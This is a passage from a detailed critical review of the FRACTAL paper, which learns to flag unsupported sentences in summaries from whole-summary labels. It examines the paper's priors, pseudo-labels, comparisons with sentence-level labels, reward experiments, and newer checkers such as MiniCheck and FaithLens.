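| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.727 | 0.003 | 2.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.078 | 5.39 | 0.60 |

Under the preprint's formula, two similar sentences add about twice as much to the loss when both are unsupported as when they have opposite labels. The published version corrects this, so it no longer penalizes flagging a sentence just because a similar one exists.

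The results barely changed after the correction. With cosine and correlation priors on WikiCatSum, AUC-ROC was 0.641 in the preprint and 0.639 in the published paper. On long answers to questions, where the correlation prior alone had a weight of 0.4, it was 0.528 in both versions. The best weights are also the same in both. Either the exact form of the pair term matters very little, or the code computed the same thing for both versions and only the description changed.

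### Results with the priors

The ablation on WikiCatSum adds the priors one at a time. The table also includes the two priors that can score sentences without training on summary labels.

| Method on WikiCatSum | Weight of the prior terms | AUC-ROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity alone | – | 0.408 | – |
| Bag loss alone | 0 | 0.478 | 0.065 |
| Bag loss and correlation prior | 0.3 | 0.518 | 0.005 |
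| Bag loss and cosine prior | 0.2 | 0.636 | 0.019 |
| Entailment model alone | – | 0.639 | – |
| Bag loss, cosine and correlation priors | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.639 | 0.021 |
| Bag loss and entailment prior | 0.4 | 0.643 | 0.024 |

Makhija and colleagues conclude that combining the bag loss with a prior works better than using either alone. The results on this dataset clearly support that conclusion for the cosine prior. With the entailment prior, the combination's AUC-ROC is only 0.004 higher than the entailment model's, a sixth of the standard deviation between runs, so the two are tied on that metric. The combination has a larger area under the precision–recall curve, at 0.881 against 0.817.

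Even with a tie, FRACTAL's scorer is useful because it is far smaller. A user gets roughly the entailment model's ranking without running 11 billion weights on every sentence. But a network trained only to imitate the entailment scores, without summary labels, might do just as well. FRACTAL doesn't include that comparison, so it's unclear how much the summary labels contribute to the 0.643.

Used alone, the correlation prior raises AUC-ROC from 0.478 to 0.518 but lowers area under the precision–recall curve from 0.829 to 0.719 and accuracy from 0.569 to 0.391. Most test sentences are supported, so a model with 39% accuracy must be flagging many supported ones. This fits the reasoning above that the pair term favours flagging every sentence of a flagged summary, although other explanations are possible. Adding the correlation prior to the cosine prior gains 0.003, which is well within the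 noise.

On AquaMuSe, the hints work better on their own. Cosine similarity reaches 0.632 and the entailment model 0.793, compared with 0.747 for the bag loss. The only AquaMuSe result with priors and without a further training step is in the preprint, where Makhija and colleagues report 0.789 with the cosine and correlation priors. That beats the bag loss and cosine similarity by far more than the variation between runs, but falls just short of the entailment model, which was not trained on any AquaMuSe labels. FRACTAL overtakes that model only after retraining on pseudo-labels. Neither version of the paper tests the entailment prior on AquaMuSe, even though the entailment model there is the strongest hint in the study.

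The published paper also reports the priors on three tasks other than summarisation.

| Task | Cosine alone | Bag loss alone | With cosine prior | With correlation prior | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that answer a question | 0.455 | 0.662 | 0.668 | 0.629 | – |
| Irrelevant sentences in long answers | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.517 | 0.528 | 0.537 |
| Faulty steps in mathematical solutions | 0.510 | 0.562 | 0.573 | 0.577 | 0.588 |

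Makhija and colleagues describe the benefits of point and pair priors as additive across all tasks. The long-answer results support this best, since each varies by only 0.003 or 0.004 between runs. But combining both priors with the labels scores 0.537 there, barely above the 0.535 that plain cosine similarity scores without training. With the cosine prior alone, the trained model scores lower than cosine similarity itself. The mathematical results rise in the order the claim predicts, but by no more than their standard deviations. For sentences that answer a question, the correlation prior lowers the result, and the grid search gave it a weight of zero.

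### Two bad signals and a better model

On WikiCatSum, the bag loss and the cosine prior together reach 0.636, even though cosine similarity alone ranks sentences backwards and the bag loss alone does slightly worse than chance. This needs explaining, because a prior that ranks sentences backwards should make the minimum settle on intact sentences.

Much of the gain seems to come from correcting whatever went wrong with the bag loss in that experiment. When supported summaries make up 30%, 40%, 60% or 70% of the training set, the cosine prior adds 0.017, 0.049, 0.012 and 0.063 respectively. The gain is 0.158 at 50%, the share in the main experiment, so the main table shows a far larger gain than the prior gives at the other shares. Results with the cosine prior also vary much less, from 0.618 to 0.636, compared with 0.478 to 0.617 for the bag loss alone.

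The steadiness may come more from the general level of the cosine prior than from how it ranks sentences. Nearly all the hints lie above 0.5, so they push the network to score sentences as supported unless a label forces a different score. In a flagged summary, the bag loss lowers one score and the prior keeps the rest high, which is the right pattern when only one or two sentences have changed. This would help even if the differences between the hints were useless or slightly harmful.

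The pooling experiments are compatible with this. The cosine and correlation priors raised AUC-ROC by 0.15 to 0.17 with the minimum, the product and the generalised mean. The product lowers every score in a flagged summary, so a general upward pull would partly offset this effect too. A simple, direct test would be to replace each sentence's cosine prior with the average of all the cosine priors and train again. If the result stayed near 0.636, the improvement would not have come from similarity to the source.

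### Similar to the source, and wrong

Similarity is a poor guide to support, as the moth's altered wingspan shows (16–25 mm instead of 42–50 mm). Both versions are short statements about the moth's wingspan, so an encoder that places texts with similar meanings close together will give them nearly the same embedding. The prior compares that embedding with a vector for the source, which also has to represent the moth's range, markings, flight season and food plants. The two versions therefore get almost the same cosine prior, and the point term pulls the false wingspan towards "supported" about as strongly as it pulls the true one.

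A sound sentence can be less similar to the rest of the source than a bland invention is. One possible example is the end of the original entry, which lists plants that the larvae eat, mostly by their Latin names. The altered sentences in WikiCatSum come from language models that fill gaps with whatever is most likely in context. If that makes them more typical of their subject than the originals, it would explain why they are more similar to the source on average, though Makhija and colleagues don't discuss this reversal.

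An entailment model at least processes both texts together and can detect that two numbers differ. Its score of 0.639 on WikiCatSum shows that this is hard, perhaps because the evidence for one sentence may be a few words in several long documents.

Sentiment researchers had met the same difficulty long before. *Seeing stars* (2005), on predicting the star ratings of reviews, needed a measure under which similar reviews would have similar ratings. The usual choice was the cosine similarity of their word counts, but vocabulary overlap turned out to be a doubtful guide to whether two ratings were close. The paper instead used the percentage of a review's opinion sentences that are positive, because it is linked to the rating. Even this measure has exceptions, such as a review that praises many things before it describes a fatal flaw. Similarly, one unsupported sentence can determine the label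 of a summary whose other sentences are all supported.

### Similarity terms before FRACTAL

Makhija and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied such priors in MIL or LLP before. Their point priors may well be new in this setting, but the pair prior has a close ancestor, which they cite among earlier work on LLP. Kotzias, Denil and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Multi-Instance Transfer Learning*, inferred the sentiment of sentences from the ratings of whole film reviews, and published a fuller account in 2015. Their loss has two parts:

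J = Σ W(xᵢ, xⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)² + λ Σ (average score in the review − review label)².

The left-hand sum runs over pairs of sentences. W is e raised to minus the squared distance between two embeddings, so it is 1 for identical sentences and close to 0 for distant ones. The sum therefore penalises similar sentences for having different scores and puts almost no penalty on dissimilar ones. The right-hand sum is a bag loss that pools sentence scores by averaging. Neither sum works well alone, because giving every sentence the same score reduces the similarity term to zero, and the bag loss carries no information from one review to another. With both, a phrase that recurs in favourable reviews can get a high score wherever it appears.

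The training set had 25,000 reviews with about 312,000 sentences. The scorer was a logistic regression on 24-dimensional embeddings and took about three minutes to train on a laptop. Kotzias and colleagues labelled 2,000 sentences by hand and tested the model on the half that came from test reviews. Trained only on review labels, it classified 85.5% of them correctly, about the same as the 84.5% reached by an existing sentiment tool trained on labels for individual phrases.

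Kotzias and colleagues warn that the method depends on a good similarity measure. Their embeddings came from a network trained to predict review sentiment, so sentences that lay close together tended to share a sentiment. FRACTAL lacks this advantage because its embeddings come from a general-purpose encoder, which groups sentences by topic.

The other advantage comes from the task, so a better encoder would not supply it. Sentiment depends mostly on the sentence itself, so "the acting was dreadful" is negative in any review, whereas support depends on both the sentence and its source. The same sentence giving a wingspan of 42–50 mm can be supported in one moth's summary and unsupported in another's. A pair prior computed from the two sentences alone gives this pair a value of 1, and the loss then penalises the correct labels for differing. Comparing each sentence together with its best-matching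 source passage would avoid this, but would require finding that passage.

A related term appears in *WSDMS* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which looks for misinforming sentences in news articles when only the whole article is labelled fake or real. The labels are for truth rather than support, but the structure is the same, since each article is a bag of about 30 sentences. The model links each sentence to Twitter discussions of the article and uses them to help score the sentence. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to sentences that relate closely to the headline.

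Yang and colleagues begin from the intuition that similar sentences should get similar predictions. Half the weight in their loss goes to the squared error on the article's label and half to a consistency term, which they print as

C = Σ exp(−‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² × ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²),

where the s are representations of sentences and the p are predicted probabilities for the two classes. Minimising this doesn't do what the intuition asks. For two identical sentences the exponent is 0 and the cost is 1 whatever the predictions, so nothing binds them together. For two sentences at a squared distance of 4, equal predictions cost 1 and opposite ones about 0.0003. The printed term drives dissimilar sentences apart and leaves similar ones alone, almost the reverse of FRACTAL's. Reversing its sign wouldn't repair it, because the strongest pressure to agree would then fall on the least similar sentences. The formula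 also can't lie between 0 and 1, as Yang and colleagues say it does, since each sentence paired with itself already adds 1. The code may compute something else.

Their ablation replaced the whole loss with an ordinary log-likelihood, which made the results worse on PolitiFact, one of three datasets. Because this removed the consistency term and changed the bag loss at the same time, the ablation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

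As a system, though, WSDMS provides fair evidence for using article labels. Three annotators marked the misinforming sentences in the test articles, and Yang and colleagues trained competing models on 70% of those labels. With 1,056 article verdicts from PolitiFact and no sentence labels, WSDMS reached an F1 of 0.655 on sentences, against 0.584 for the best competitor. With 21,913 verdicts on entertainment news from GossipCop, it reached 0.646, against 0.576. When it trained on the same small set of articles as its competitors, its F1 on PolitiFact dropped to 0.527, below most of theirs, so its advantage came from the supply of cheap labels. HaMI, a detector that treats tokens as instances, also has a smoothness term, which applies to adjacent tokens.

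### What chose the weights

Makhija and colleagues argue that the weights compensate for priors that are wrong. They describe the priors as coarse signals, and the grid search can reduce a prior's weight or set it to zero when the prior doesn't help, as it did with the correlation prior for sentences that answer a question. They also say that the priors should suit the task. Cosine similarity is a sensible guide to whether a sentence is relevant to a question, in their view, but a factuality task could use something better. By that standard, cosine similarity is a strange choice for summaries, where the labels record whether the source supports a sentence.

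The reply holds only if the search has a way to measure which weights are good. Makhija and colleagues note in the preprint that performance is sensitive to the weights. A natural way to choose them is by AUC-ROC on sentences from a validation set, which is kept apart from both the training and test data. But that requires sentence labels, which the method is supposed to do without. A few hundred might be enough and would still be far cheaper than labelling the training set, but a team with only summary labels wouldn't have them.

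The paper doesn't say which measure was used to choose the weights or whether that measure relied on sentence labels. It describes validation sets for the mathematical solutions, the long answers and one retrieval dataset, but none for AquaMuSe or WikiCatSum. If the search for weights used test sentences from those two datasets, their results with priors are somewhat too high, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck. Yang and colleagues validated their equal weighting on a small hold-out set, but don't say whether its labels covered sentences or articles.

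In principle, summary labels could be used to make the choice. The retrieval results in FRACTAL allow a rough check because they include scores for both whole passages and sentences.

| Model for finding answers | AUC-ROC on passages | AUC-ROC on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Bag loss and cosine prior | 0.683 | 0.669 |
| Response-level model | 0.681 | 0.583 |
| Bag loss alone | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| Bag loss, cosine and correlation priors | 0.665 | 0.625 |

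The three bag-loss models rank in the same order on passages as on sentences, so choosing weights by passage labels would have given the right ones. However, the margins are tiny compared with the standard deviations, which are 0.05 or more. Ranking by passage labels would also have put the response-level model, by far the worst of the four at scoring sentences, ahead of the plain bag loss.

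## Pseudo-labels, and bag labels compared with sentence labels

After training with the bag loss and the priors, the model can score every sentence in the training set, but the sentences still have no labels. Makhija and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which they use the scores to infer a label for each sentence, called a pseudo-label, and then train the model on these labels as if an annotator had supplied them.

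### From scores to labels

The labelling step, which FRACTAL calls PsLab, handles one summary at a time:

1. If the reviewer passed the summary, every sentence gets the label 1.
2. If the reviewer flagged it, each sentence gets its likelier label: 1 for a score above 0.5 and 0 for a score below.
3. If a flagged summary still has no 0 after that, the sentence with the lowest score gets one.

In the running example, the reviewer flagged a summary whose sentences score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95. All four scores are above 0.5, so the second step labels every sentence 1, which contradicts the flag. The third step then changes the third sentence's label to 0, giving 1, 1, 0, 1. If the second and third sentences had scored 0.3 and 0.2, the second step would have labelled both 0 and the third step would have changed nothing.

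These labels are the most probable ones that agree with the verdict, provided the scores are independent probabilities. The probability of a whole labelling is then a product with one factor per sentence, so choosing the likelier label for each sentence gives the largest product. Here that gives four 1s, with a probability of 0.41, but the flag requires at least one 0. Changing a sentence with score p from 1 to 0 multiplies the product by (1 − p)/p, which is 0.11, 0.25, 0.67 and 0.05 for the four sentences. This factor is largest for the lowest score, so the best single change is always there. All four factors are below 1, so a second change would make the labelling less probable. Changing the third sentence gives a probability of 0.27, compared with 0.10 for the second. Makhija and colleagues prove the same result for labels with more than two values, such as grades of relevance from 0 to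 4.

The main benefit of pseudo-labels is that every sentence contributes to training, including the sentences of supported summaries that the minimum leaves unused. Half the training summaries in WikiCatSum are supported, so roughly 100,000 of its 209,000 pseudo-labels follow directly from the verdicts.

The labels in flagged summaries are much less certain. Even if the model's probabilities are accurate, the chosen labelling of the running example has only a 46% chance of being right, but retraining treats it as correct. Given the flag, the second sentence has a 34% chance of being unsupported, yet it gets the same label as a sentence from a supported summary. PsLab also tends to mark too few faults. Word replacement altered all seven sentences of the moth entry, and if the model scored all seven above 0.5, PsLab would mark only one as unsupported and mislabel the other six. The cosine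 prior makes this more likely because it keeps most scores above 0.5.

Other fields use similar schemes. In work on microscope slides, the slide is the bag and its small patches are the instances. *Weakly Semi-supervised Whole Slide Image Classification by Two-level Cross Consistency Supervision* (2025) describes the general approach, in which all patches of a negative slide get the negative label and researchers choose among several methods for labelling the patches of a positive slide. *Detecting Scarce and Sparse Anomalous* (2025) uses a more cautious rule for flagged bags. It labels the most suspicious instance as faulty and, to keep the classes balanced, the least suspicious one as sound. In the running example, the third sentence would get a 0, the fourth a 1, and the doubtful second sentence no label from this step.

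*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which looks for signals of truth inside language models, deals with the undercounting by fixing the expected share of positive instances in positive bags beforehand. For summaries, this would mean pooling the sentences of all flagged summaries and labelling the lowest-scoring share as unsupported. In Bouke's sample from RAGTruth, the right share would be about a quarter. Used alone, the rule could leave some flagged summaries with no sentence labelled 0, though adding PsLab's last step would fix that. The rule also needs a value for the share, and the most obvious source is a small set of sentence labels.

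### What retraining adds

The AquaMuSe figures below come from the 2024 preprint. Standard deviations between runs are in brackets.

| Dataset | AUC-ROC before retraining | AUC-ROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| WikiCatSum | 0.643 (0.024) | 0.643 (0.031) |
| AquaMuSe, preprint | 0.789 (0.004) | 0.814 (0.006) |

Makhija and colleagues write that pseudo-labelling improves on the bag loss with priors for all tasks. It clearly does on AquaMuSe, where it raises the small network above the entailment model's 0.793, to a final figure of 0.815 in the published paper.

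On WikiCatSum, retraining does not clearly improve on the best earlier model, which uses the entailment prior. Accuracy rises from 0.652 to 0.665, but area under the precision–recall curve falls from 0.881 to 0.875, and all these changes are small compared with the variation between runs. Even over the model with cosine and correlation priors, the gain in AUC-ROC is only 0.004. The gains outside summarisation are also within the variation between runs, at 0.019 for finding sentences that answer a question and 0.005 for finding faulty steps in mathematical solutions.

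The quality of the first model probably explains much of the difference between the two summary datasets. Suppose one of the four sentences in a flagged summary is unsupported, and the scores of supported and unsupported sentences follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width. A model with an AUC-ROC of 0.64 would then give the unsupported sentence the lowest score about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. At 0.79, it would do so about 60% of the time. Each wrong choice mislabels two sentences, because a supported sentence gets a 0 and the unsupported one keeps its 1. On WikiCatSum, then, much of what the second model learns about unsupported sentences may come from the first model's mistakes.

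### The same network with sentence labels

Training the same network on sentence labels shows how much accuracy it loses by learning from verdicts on whole summaries.

On WikiCatSum, the complete FRACTAL method reaches an AUC-ROC of 0.643 with 45,000 summary labels, while training on 209,000 sentence labels reaches 0.831. On AquaMuSe, the figures are 0.815 with 3,000 summary labels and 0.878 with 13,500 sentence labels.

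FRACTAL reports in its abstract that its method reaches up to 93% of the fully supervised model's performance with around 10% of the labels. Both numbers come from MultiSpanQA, where the task is to find the sentences that answer a question. The AUC-ROC there is 0.687 with 5,000 passage labels and 0.734 with 47,000 sentence labels, a ratio of 93.6%. The two summary datasets have about 22% as many summary labels as sentence labels.

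Dividing one AUC-ROC by another also flatters the weaker model, because guessing already scores 0.5. On MultiSpanQA, random scores would reach 68% of supervised performance by this calculation. A fairer measure subtracts 0.5 from both figures first, which gives the share of the supervised model's gain over guessing:

(0.643 − 0.5) / (0.831 − 0.5) = 0.43 on WikiCatSum, and (0.815 − 0.5) / (0.878 − 0.5) = 0.83 on AquaMuSe.

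The table shows both calculations for all the datasets with AUC-ROC results. QA-Feedback is the set of long answers, and PRM800K is the set of mathematical solutions.

| Dataset | AUC-ROC, FRACTAL | AUC-ROC, sentence labels | Simple ratio | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AquaMuSe | 0.815 | 0.878 | 92.8% | 83% |
| MultiSpanQA | 0.687 | 0.734 | 93.6% | 80% |
| PRM800K | 0.593 | 0.652 | 91.0% | 61% |
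| WikiCatSum | 0.643 | 0.831 | 77.4% | 43% |
| QA-Feedback | 0.537 | 0.652 | 82.4% | 24% |

The simple ratio is similar for PRM800K and AquaMuSe, although FRACTAL recovers far less of the available improvement on PRM800K. The ratio even ranks QA-Feedback above WikiCatSum. The entailment model, which needs no summary labels from either dataset, achieves 42% of the gain on WikiCatSum and 78% on AquaMuSe.

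Makhija and colleagues also report that FRACTAL exceeds 90% of supervised performance for most datasets and metrics. Several of the high percentages come from metrics on which a useless detector does well. On MultiSpanQA, FRACTAL has an accuracy of 0.843, which is 96.7% of the supervised model's 0.872. But plain cosine similarity reaches 0.851 without finding any answer sentences. Most sentences in a passage don't contain the answer, so a detector can have high accuracy by rejecting all of them.

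On WikiCatSum, the bag loss achieves about half of the supervised gain at all five mixtures of supported and flagged summaries, so the low share doesn't seem to depend on the odd result at the balanced mixture. With a cosine prior, it achieves 52%, 46%, 45% and 57% of the gain when 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% of summaries are supported, respectively. At 50%, with both priors and before retraining, it achieves 42%.

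The team itself altered the sentences in both summary datasets, so the sentence labels cost nothing and the experiments are limited in what they can show about saving money. A developer who builds training data this way has no reason to discard the sentence labels and learn from summary labels. The experiments simulate a developer who has only real verdicts on whole summaries, and the comparison shows roughly how much accuracy that developer loses by not having sentence labels.

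### Adding a fifth of the sentence labels

A developer could also buy some sentence labels and use summary labels for the rest of the data. Makhija and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence-level loss to FRACTAL. They trained one model on only a random 20% of the sentence labels, and another on those same labels plus the remaining bags. They didn't run this experiment on AquaMuSe.

| Dataset | FRACTAL, bag labels only | 20% of sentence labels only | Both | All sentence labels |
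|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCatSum | 0.643 | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.831 |
| MultiSpanQA | 0.687 | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.734 |
| PRM800K | 0.593 | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| QA-Feedback | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.585 | 0.652 |

The combination beats FRACTAL without sentence labels on every dataset and beats the 20% model on most metrics. The paper presents this as a success, but that description omits the largest effect in the table. On WikiCatSum, adding the bag-labelled data lowers AUC-ROC from 0.773 to 0.662, far more than the standard deviations of 0.041 and 0.016, so a developer with those sentence labels would have done better without the summary labels.

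The result is the opposite on MultiSpanQA, where the bag data raise AUC-ROC from 0.658 to 0.691, a little more than one standard deviation. The improvements on PRM800K and QA-Feedback are 0.007 and 0.009, about the size of the noise.

Makhija and colleagues don't discuss the fall on WikiCatSum. In principle, the extra data shouldn't do this much damage, because a search over the loss weights could set those of the bag loss and the priors close to zero and recover something like the 20% model. Pseudo-labelling may have prevented that. If the team applied it as usual, they added about 167,000 pseudo-labels to 42,000 true labels, and many of the pseudo-labels in flagged summaries would have been wrong. The 20% model ranks sentences much better than the bag-trained one, so it would be the natural choice for producing pseudo-labels. Nobody seems to have tried this on these data, and it might make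 the extra data improve the results.

The 20% results also show that neither kind of label is always better when the numbers of labels are similar. On WikiCatSum, training on a fifth of the sentence labels, about 42,000, scores 0.130 higher than training on the 45,000 summary labels. On MultiSpanQA, training on 9,400 sentence labels scores 0.029 lower than training on 5,000 passage labels. One likely reason for the WikiCatSum result is that a random sample of sentence labels includes known unsupported sentences, which summary labels almost never provide.

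### What a label costs

Judging a summary usually takes much more work than judging a sentence, so comparing the two by number of labels understates the effort of labelling summaries. To pass a four-sentence summary, a reviewer has to check all four sentences against the source, which is the same work as labelling each of them. Flagging a summary can be quicker, because the reviewer may stop at the first unsupported sentence.

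Suppose that half of all four-sentence summaries are supported and the others have one unsupported sentence in a random position. A reviewer who labels the whole summary can stop at the first unsupported sentence, so they check 4 sentences in a supported summary and an average of 2.5 in an unsupported one, or 3.25 overall. A reviewer who labels every sentence always checks 4, which is about 23% more checking for four times as many labels. Including the time needed to read the source, which is the same in both cases, would make the relative difference smaller still.

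A reviewer who stops early also knows which sentence caused the flag. In the running example, someone who reads in order and stops at the third sentence has found the first two supported and the third unsupported. Recording this would take one click and supply three of the four sentence labels, including the unsupported one, which a verdict on the whole summary doesn't identify. For new annotation, asking only for that verdict therefore discards most of what the reviewer has learned. Summary labels make more sense when they already exist, for instance in old quality reviews or user complaints, or when reviewers give quick overall impressions without checking each sentence, though such impressions are less reliable.

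The measured cost of labelling varies with the task. For the QA-Feedback data in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) paid workers either to mark the errors in one answer or to compare four answers to the same question in pairs. Both tasks took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65 per question, so Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback is no more expensive. However, marking errors cost four times as much per answer. That task also included identifying missing information and rewriting the answer, which a developer who only needs to find bad sentences could leave out. Workers agreed more about each type of error than about which answer was better.

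Mathematical solutions are the clearest case for bag labels, because a program can often check the final answer against a known one, while people have to label the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced PRM800K, reports 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After filtering, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. In the first phase, labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. The team later favoured solutions that its current model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, and small experiments suggested that this improved the trained model. For summaries, one would similarly request sentence labels when a reviewer has flagged a summary but the model scores every sentence as supported.

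*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar choice for reasoning steps, between manual labels, which are reliable but expensive, and labels inferred from outcomes, which are cheaper but indirect. It instead uses a symbolic checker to build faulty chains of reasoning in which the position of the first error is known.

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins et al., 2024) studied feedback on generated images and found that, for a fixed budget, fine-grained feedback sometimes produced worse models than coarse feedback. Fine-grained feedback did help in controlled settings where the relevant attributes were known. Summaries are probably closer to those settings, because whether a source supports a sentence is a fairly well-defined attribute. However, no study has compared sentence labels with summary labels on real summaries for the same amount of annotator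 time.

### Using the scores as rewards

The scores can also help train the language model that writes the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces an answer, a second model trained on human judgements gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Usually the whole answer gets one reward. Wu and colleagues instead gave a reward after each segment, so that a bad sentence lowered the reward at the point where it occurred. For relevance, the reward was +1 if their reward model predicted no error in the segment and −1 otherwise.

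Reinforcement learning with reward models trained on human markings produced somewhat better answers than training on preferences. Annotators preferred its answers in 30.5% of comparisons and the preference-trained model's in 24.5%; the rest were ties. Its answers were better mainly because they had fewer factual errors and were more complete. Reinforcement learning did little or nothing to reduce irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, even with human labels.

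Makhija and colleagues reused this set-up but replaced the human relevance labels with scores from a model trained only on preferences between answers. The scorer is weak, with an AUC-ROC of 0.537 on single sentences. They report that ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, rose slightly from 42.85 to 43.22.

ROUGE is a poor measure for this comparison. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, all four systems scored between 48.96 and 49.93, although human judges found clear differences between them. The FRACTAL preprint reports 48.96 for training on preferences, 49.04 with FRACTAL's scores and 49.12 with human labels. Wu and colleagues also report 48.96, but for the model before any reinforcement learning; their preference-trained model scored 49.84. If the preprint's baseline came from the wrong row of the earlier results, FRACTAL's 49.04 would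 be a drop from 49.84. The two teams may also have obtained the same number by coincidence.

The published paper adds a comparison that contradicts its conclusion. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, judged which system's answer was more relevant to each question. In the results table, the preference-trained baseline won 62.7% of the comparisons and the system trained with FRACTAL's scores won 37.3%. Read literally, the table shows that the new rewards reduced the relevance they were meant to improve. The text mentions the ROUGE gain but not this result.

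The two percentages may be in the wrong rows. In a 2024 NeurIPS workshop abstract, Makhija and colleagues claimed a 6% improvement on question answering from these rewards, which shows that they believed the effect was positive. But neither the ROUGE scores nor the relevance comparison gives 6%, in either order, and the abstract of the published paper replaces that claim with the result on mathematics. In February 2026, the ACL Anthology, the official archive, showed no erratum or revision for the paper. Until the team corrects the table or somebody repeats the comparison with the released code, the experiment on long answers can't count as evidence that the scores make good rewards.

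The result on mathematics is better. Makhija and colleagues trained T5-base, a small and fairly old language model, on PRM800K problems. It answered 18.93% of the test problems correctly when trained with one reward per solution, and 24.17% when trained with FRACTAL's rewards for each step. FRACTAL's AUC-ROC on PRM800K is 0.593, so the gain suggests that a scorer can be useful for training even when it finds individual faulty steps only modestly well.

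The two accuracies have no error bars. The experiment also has no version with rewards from human step labels, so it doesn't show how much of the possible benefit FRACTAL achieves. Nor does it show whether the difference in accuracy came from the scores or just from the frequency of the rewards. Shuffling the step scores within each solution before training would test this, because it keeps the number and size of the rewards but removes the information about which steps are wrong.

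Makhija and colleagues expect a newer method, Implicit PRM, to do better on such problems in some cases. It also learns from labels on whole solutions, but it calculates the reward for each step by comparing how probable the partial solution is under two language models, the one being trained and a fixed reference. Each reward therefore depends on earlier steps, whereas FRACTAL scores every step on its own. Makhija and colleagues did not test the two methods against each other, and they note that the published results for Implicit PRM also come from stronger language models than T5-base.

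## Sentence-level checkers that need no summary labels

A developer can also score sentences with a ready-made checker, without training on any of their own summaries. A checker takes a source and one sentence and outputs a score for whether the source supports the sentence. Some checkers are small models trained only for this task, on entailment data or on claims written by a language model. Others, usually called language-model judges, are large general-purpose models prompted to give a verdict. FRACTAL's entailment prior comes from an early trained checker, and later trained checkers are much better.

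### How MiniCheck gets its training pairs

Unsupported sentences with human labels are scarce, so Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, had GPT-4 write most of the material they needed. Their first method keeps a claim fixed and varies the source. One claim, from Wikipedia, is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people. The method has four steps:

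1. A language model splits the claim into separate facts, here the size of the group and the capacity of the stadium.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence gives an original figure of 1,500 and the other reports that a renovation doubled it.
3. GPT-4 writes a short article that includes all these sentences, so the article supports the claim.
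4. GPT-4 writes another article with one sentence left out, such as the one about the renovation. Nothing now supports the capacity, so the claim as a whole is unsupported.

Leaving out a sentence often changes nothing. Tang and colleagues discarded the 53% of shortened articles that still supported the claim.

In MiniCheck's pairs, the same claim appears with both labels, so a model can't label them all correctly without comparing the claim with the source. This design avoids the traces of editing that a model could learn to spot in FRACTAL's data.

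The second method starts from about 300 real news articles. GPT-4 summarises a third of an article in one sentence. Tang and colleagues then remove the source sentences one at a time and have GPT-4 check which facts in the summary are still supported. Each method supplies about 7,000 pairs, and 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset bring the total to 35,000. Tang and colleagues trained a language model with 770 million weights on this data, using ordinary cross-entropy.

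The three researchers judged 80 pairs by hand and settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched their verdicts on 80% of pairs from the first method and 78% from the second. The pairs still helped the model, whose balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9% without them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported items that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported items that it flags, so guessing scores 50%.

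Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which GPT-4 inserted errors into correct summary sentences, much as FRACTAL's data were made. A model trained on those examples did worse than chance on held-out pairs from their first method.

### Sources longer than the model's input

MiniCheck splits a long source into chunks of about 500 words, scores the sentence against each chunk and keeps the highest score, so one supporting chunk is enough. The default threshold for "supported" is 0.5.

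Taking the maximum fails when the evidence for a sentence is spread over two chunks, because neither supports it alone. It also makes the checker more likely to pass an unsupported sentence as the number of chunks grows. If each irrelevant chunk has a 2% chance of wrongly passing a sentence, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten chunks does so is 18%.

How much this matters depends on why sentences are unsupported. In *Where Did That Come From?*, Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) had two experts classify unsupported sentences in 45 summaries of interviews and council meetings. The source contradicted 11% of them and contained a near match for another 36%, such as a statement about the prime minister that the summary attributes to the mayor. For the remaining 53%, the source had no matching statement, so the checker must reject every chunk. The researchers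 also found that marking the relevant source sentences cut the time people spent checking long documents by 30%.

### Current benchmark results

The usual benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which combines human-labelled claims from about ten datasets. In 2024, MiniCheck scored 74.7% on it, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, at less than one four-hundredth of the cost. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* later listed a larger version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion weights, as the new state of the art.

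Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since surpassed both results in *FaithLens* with a checker of 8 billion parameters. They had a reasoning model judge and explain 52,000 existing pairs, and kept about 28,000. Each example they kept had to have the right verdict and an explanation that raised the untrained model's confidence in that verdict, and it had to improve results on varied test cases. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and explanations that led a weaker model to the right answer. Without the filtering, the average score fell from 86.4 to 81.2.

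The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The first four columns are summarisation datasets, and the last is the average over twelve datasets of all kinds.

| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail news | XSum news | Interviews | Council meetings | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion weights | 70.0 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 80.7 |
| FaithLens | 84.9 | 79.0 | 85.1 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
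| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 | 71.5 | 76.9 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 86.8 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 91.4 | 84.4 |
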